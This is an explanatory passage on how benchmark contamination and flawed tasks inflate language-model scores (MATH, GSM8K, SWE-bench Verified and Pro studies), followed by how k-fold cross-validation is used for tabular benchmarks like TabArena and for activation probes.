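An image classifier trained only on ImageNet's training images can adapt to the test set only through its developers' choices. A language model can learn the test directly, because its training text comes from much of the public web and may include test items. This leakage is called benchmark contamination.

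*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways a language model's training data can become contaminated with benchmark questions or related material. Developers may collect the benchmark's files by accident, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also fine-tune the model on similar questions and answers, or deliberately include test items to raise the score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. It cites an audit of the language model Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

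Researchers look for contamination in several ways:

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Search the training text for word sequences from the test, such as 13 words in a row | Requires the training text and misses reworded copies |
| Check whether the model finds the test's exact wording unusually predictable | Later training can hide the signal |
| Plant a unique string in the test files and see if the model can reproduce it | Misses copies that left the string out |
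| Give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest | A model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it |
| Compare scores on the original questions with scores on reworded or new ones | The new questions may be harder or easier |

One well-known comparison used GSM1k, a set of new questions written in the style of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions than on GSM8K.

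Using reworded questions to check a model for contamination requires a comparison with an uncontaminated model. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on a reworded version of HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most likely ending to a passage. The rewording had made the questions harder for every model.

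### How much contamination raises scores

The effect depends heavily on how often the test appears in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of correct answers, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to near their maximum. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers changed the wording or the numbers, which shows that the models had learned the text and not the mathematics.

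Smaller amounts of test data in the training set matter more in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned one model on 15,000 clean examples and another on a similar number that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated model scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% for the clean one.

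Rewording doesn't always remove the effect. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each, where the right answer depended on a private fact that a model could not work out. Singh then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so any difference between the versions on the same task must come from exposure to the fact. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a baseline of 25%, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks. Paraphrasing didn't change the private facts, which probably explains why the gain remained here but disappeared in the mathematics experiment.

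Training text can also contain problems equivalent to the test items but worded differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and of 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches.

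They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, but not on a related test. They estimated that reworded questions naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training items, and at that rate accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Holding back some questions from the same benchmark therefore does not remove the effect of leakage. The held-back questions resemble the leaked ones closely enough to share the benefit, much as predictions for a plot of forest improve when neighbouring plots are in the training data.

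The effect of contamination fades if training continues on other text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through a model's training and found that the advantage shrank considerably as training continued. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed this, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant at the end of training. Contamination late in training is therefore more worrying than the same number of copies early in training.

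As with the rebuilt ImageNet, rankings seem to change less than scores. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating, since a model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell 17 places. But the 47 models are old, and the result holds only while contamination affects all models about equally, because a developer who trains on the test when others don't will still gain places.

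### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, then edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and AI companies soon used it widely when presenting new models.

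OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Engineers had examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used a different name.

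That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole test. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

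OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% are broken, the sound tasks account for at most 70 points of the score, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks can be passed because their hidden tests accept incomplete solutions. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

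Like contamination, flawed tasks may distort scores more than rankings. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied another coding benchmark, in which 25 of 98 tasks depended on names that the description didn't give. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of models essentially unchanged.

One response is to publish more about each benchmark. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with audit results, checks for leakage and a second score on a cleaner subset. Another response is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI did this for GDPval, whose tasks come from experts in various professions, and now wants experienced programmers to write coding tests from scratch. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench instead keep adding recent questions that older models can't have seen.

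Private tests tend to be small because new questions are expensive. With 500 tasks and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points, nine times that of ImageNet's 50,000 images at 75% accuracy. Keeping the questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, which people found in the public benchmarks only by reading the questions.

### Where k-fold is still used

K-fold cross-validation remains standard where datasets are small and fitting a model takes little compute. The clearest example is research on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each feature, as do most of the datasets in the earlier sections.

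*TabArena* (2025) is a leading benchmark for such models. It contains 51 datasets, and *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives their sizes as 748 to 150,000 rows, with a median of 6,497. The benchmark uses nested cross-validation. The outer level has three folds, repeated ten times for the 17 datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for the other 34. Each method is therefore evaluated 17 × 30 + 34 × 9 = 816 times. Each evaluation uses eight-fold cross-validation to choose the method's settings.

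Comparing 200 settings on one small dataset takes 200 × 8 × 30 = 48,000 fits. To reduce computation, *TabPrep* (2026) used only the first three outer folds of each dataset. As a check, it ran one learner on the full set of splits, and the results differed little. The repeats matter less for an average over 51 datasets than for a single dataset, because much of the noise from individual splits cancels out.

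Like a fixed test set, TabArena lets researchers compare methods on identical cases. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes how its splits are the same for every method. The benchmark's creators also checked the datasets by hand for leakage, duplicates and wrong labels, and kept only tasks with independent cases.

The newest methods on this benchmark include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained once on a large collection of tables. Many of them take a new dataset's training rows as input and predict the remaining rows directly. Cross-validating such a model requires only k rounds of prediction on the new dataset, without repeating the original training.

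The same reasoning applies to probes, small classifiers that researchers fit to a large language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). A researcher might record 4,000 activations for each of 500 texts and fit a logistic regression to predict whether each text is true. The large model needs to process each text only once, and refitting the regression ten times takes seconds.

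Like the gene studies, probes have far more features than cases, so the same precautions apply. A researcher who tries every layer of the network and keeps the best should choose it using only the training data in each round of cross-validation. Texts that come from one template, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Paris", should stay in the same fold.
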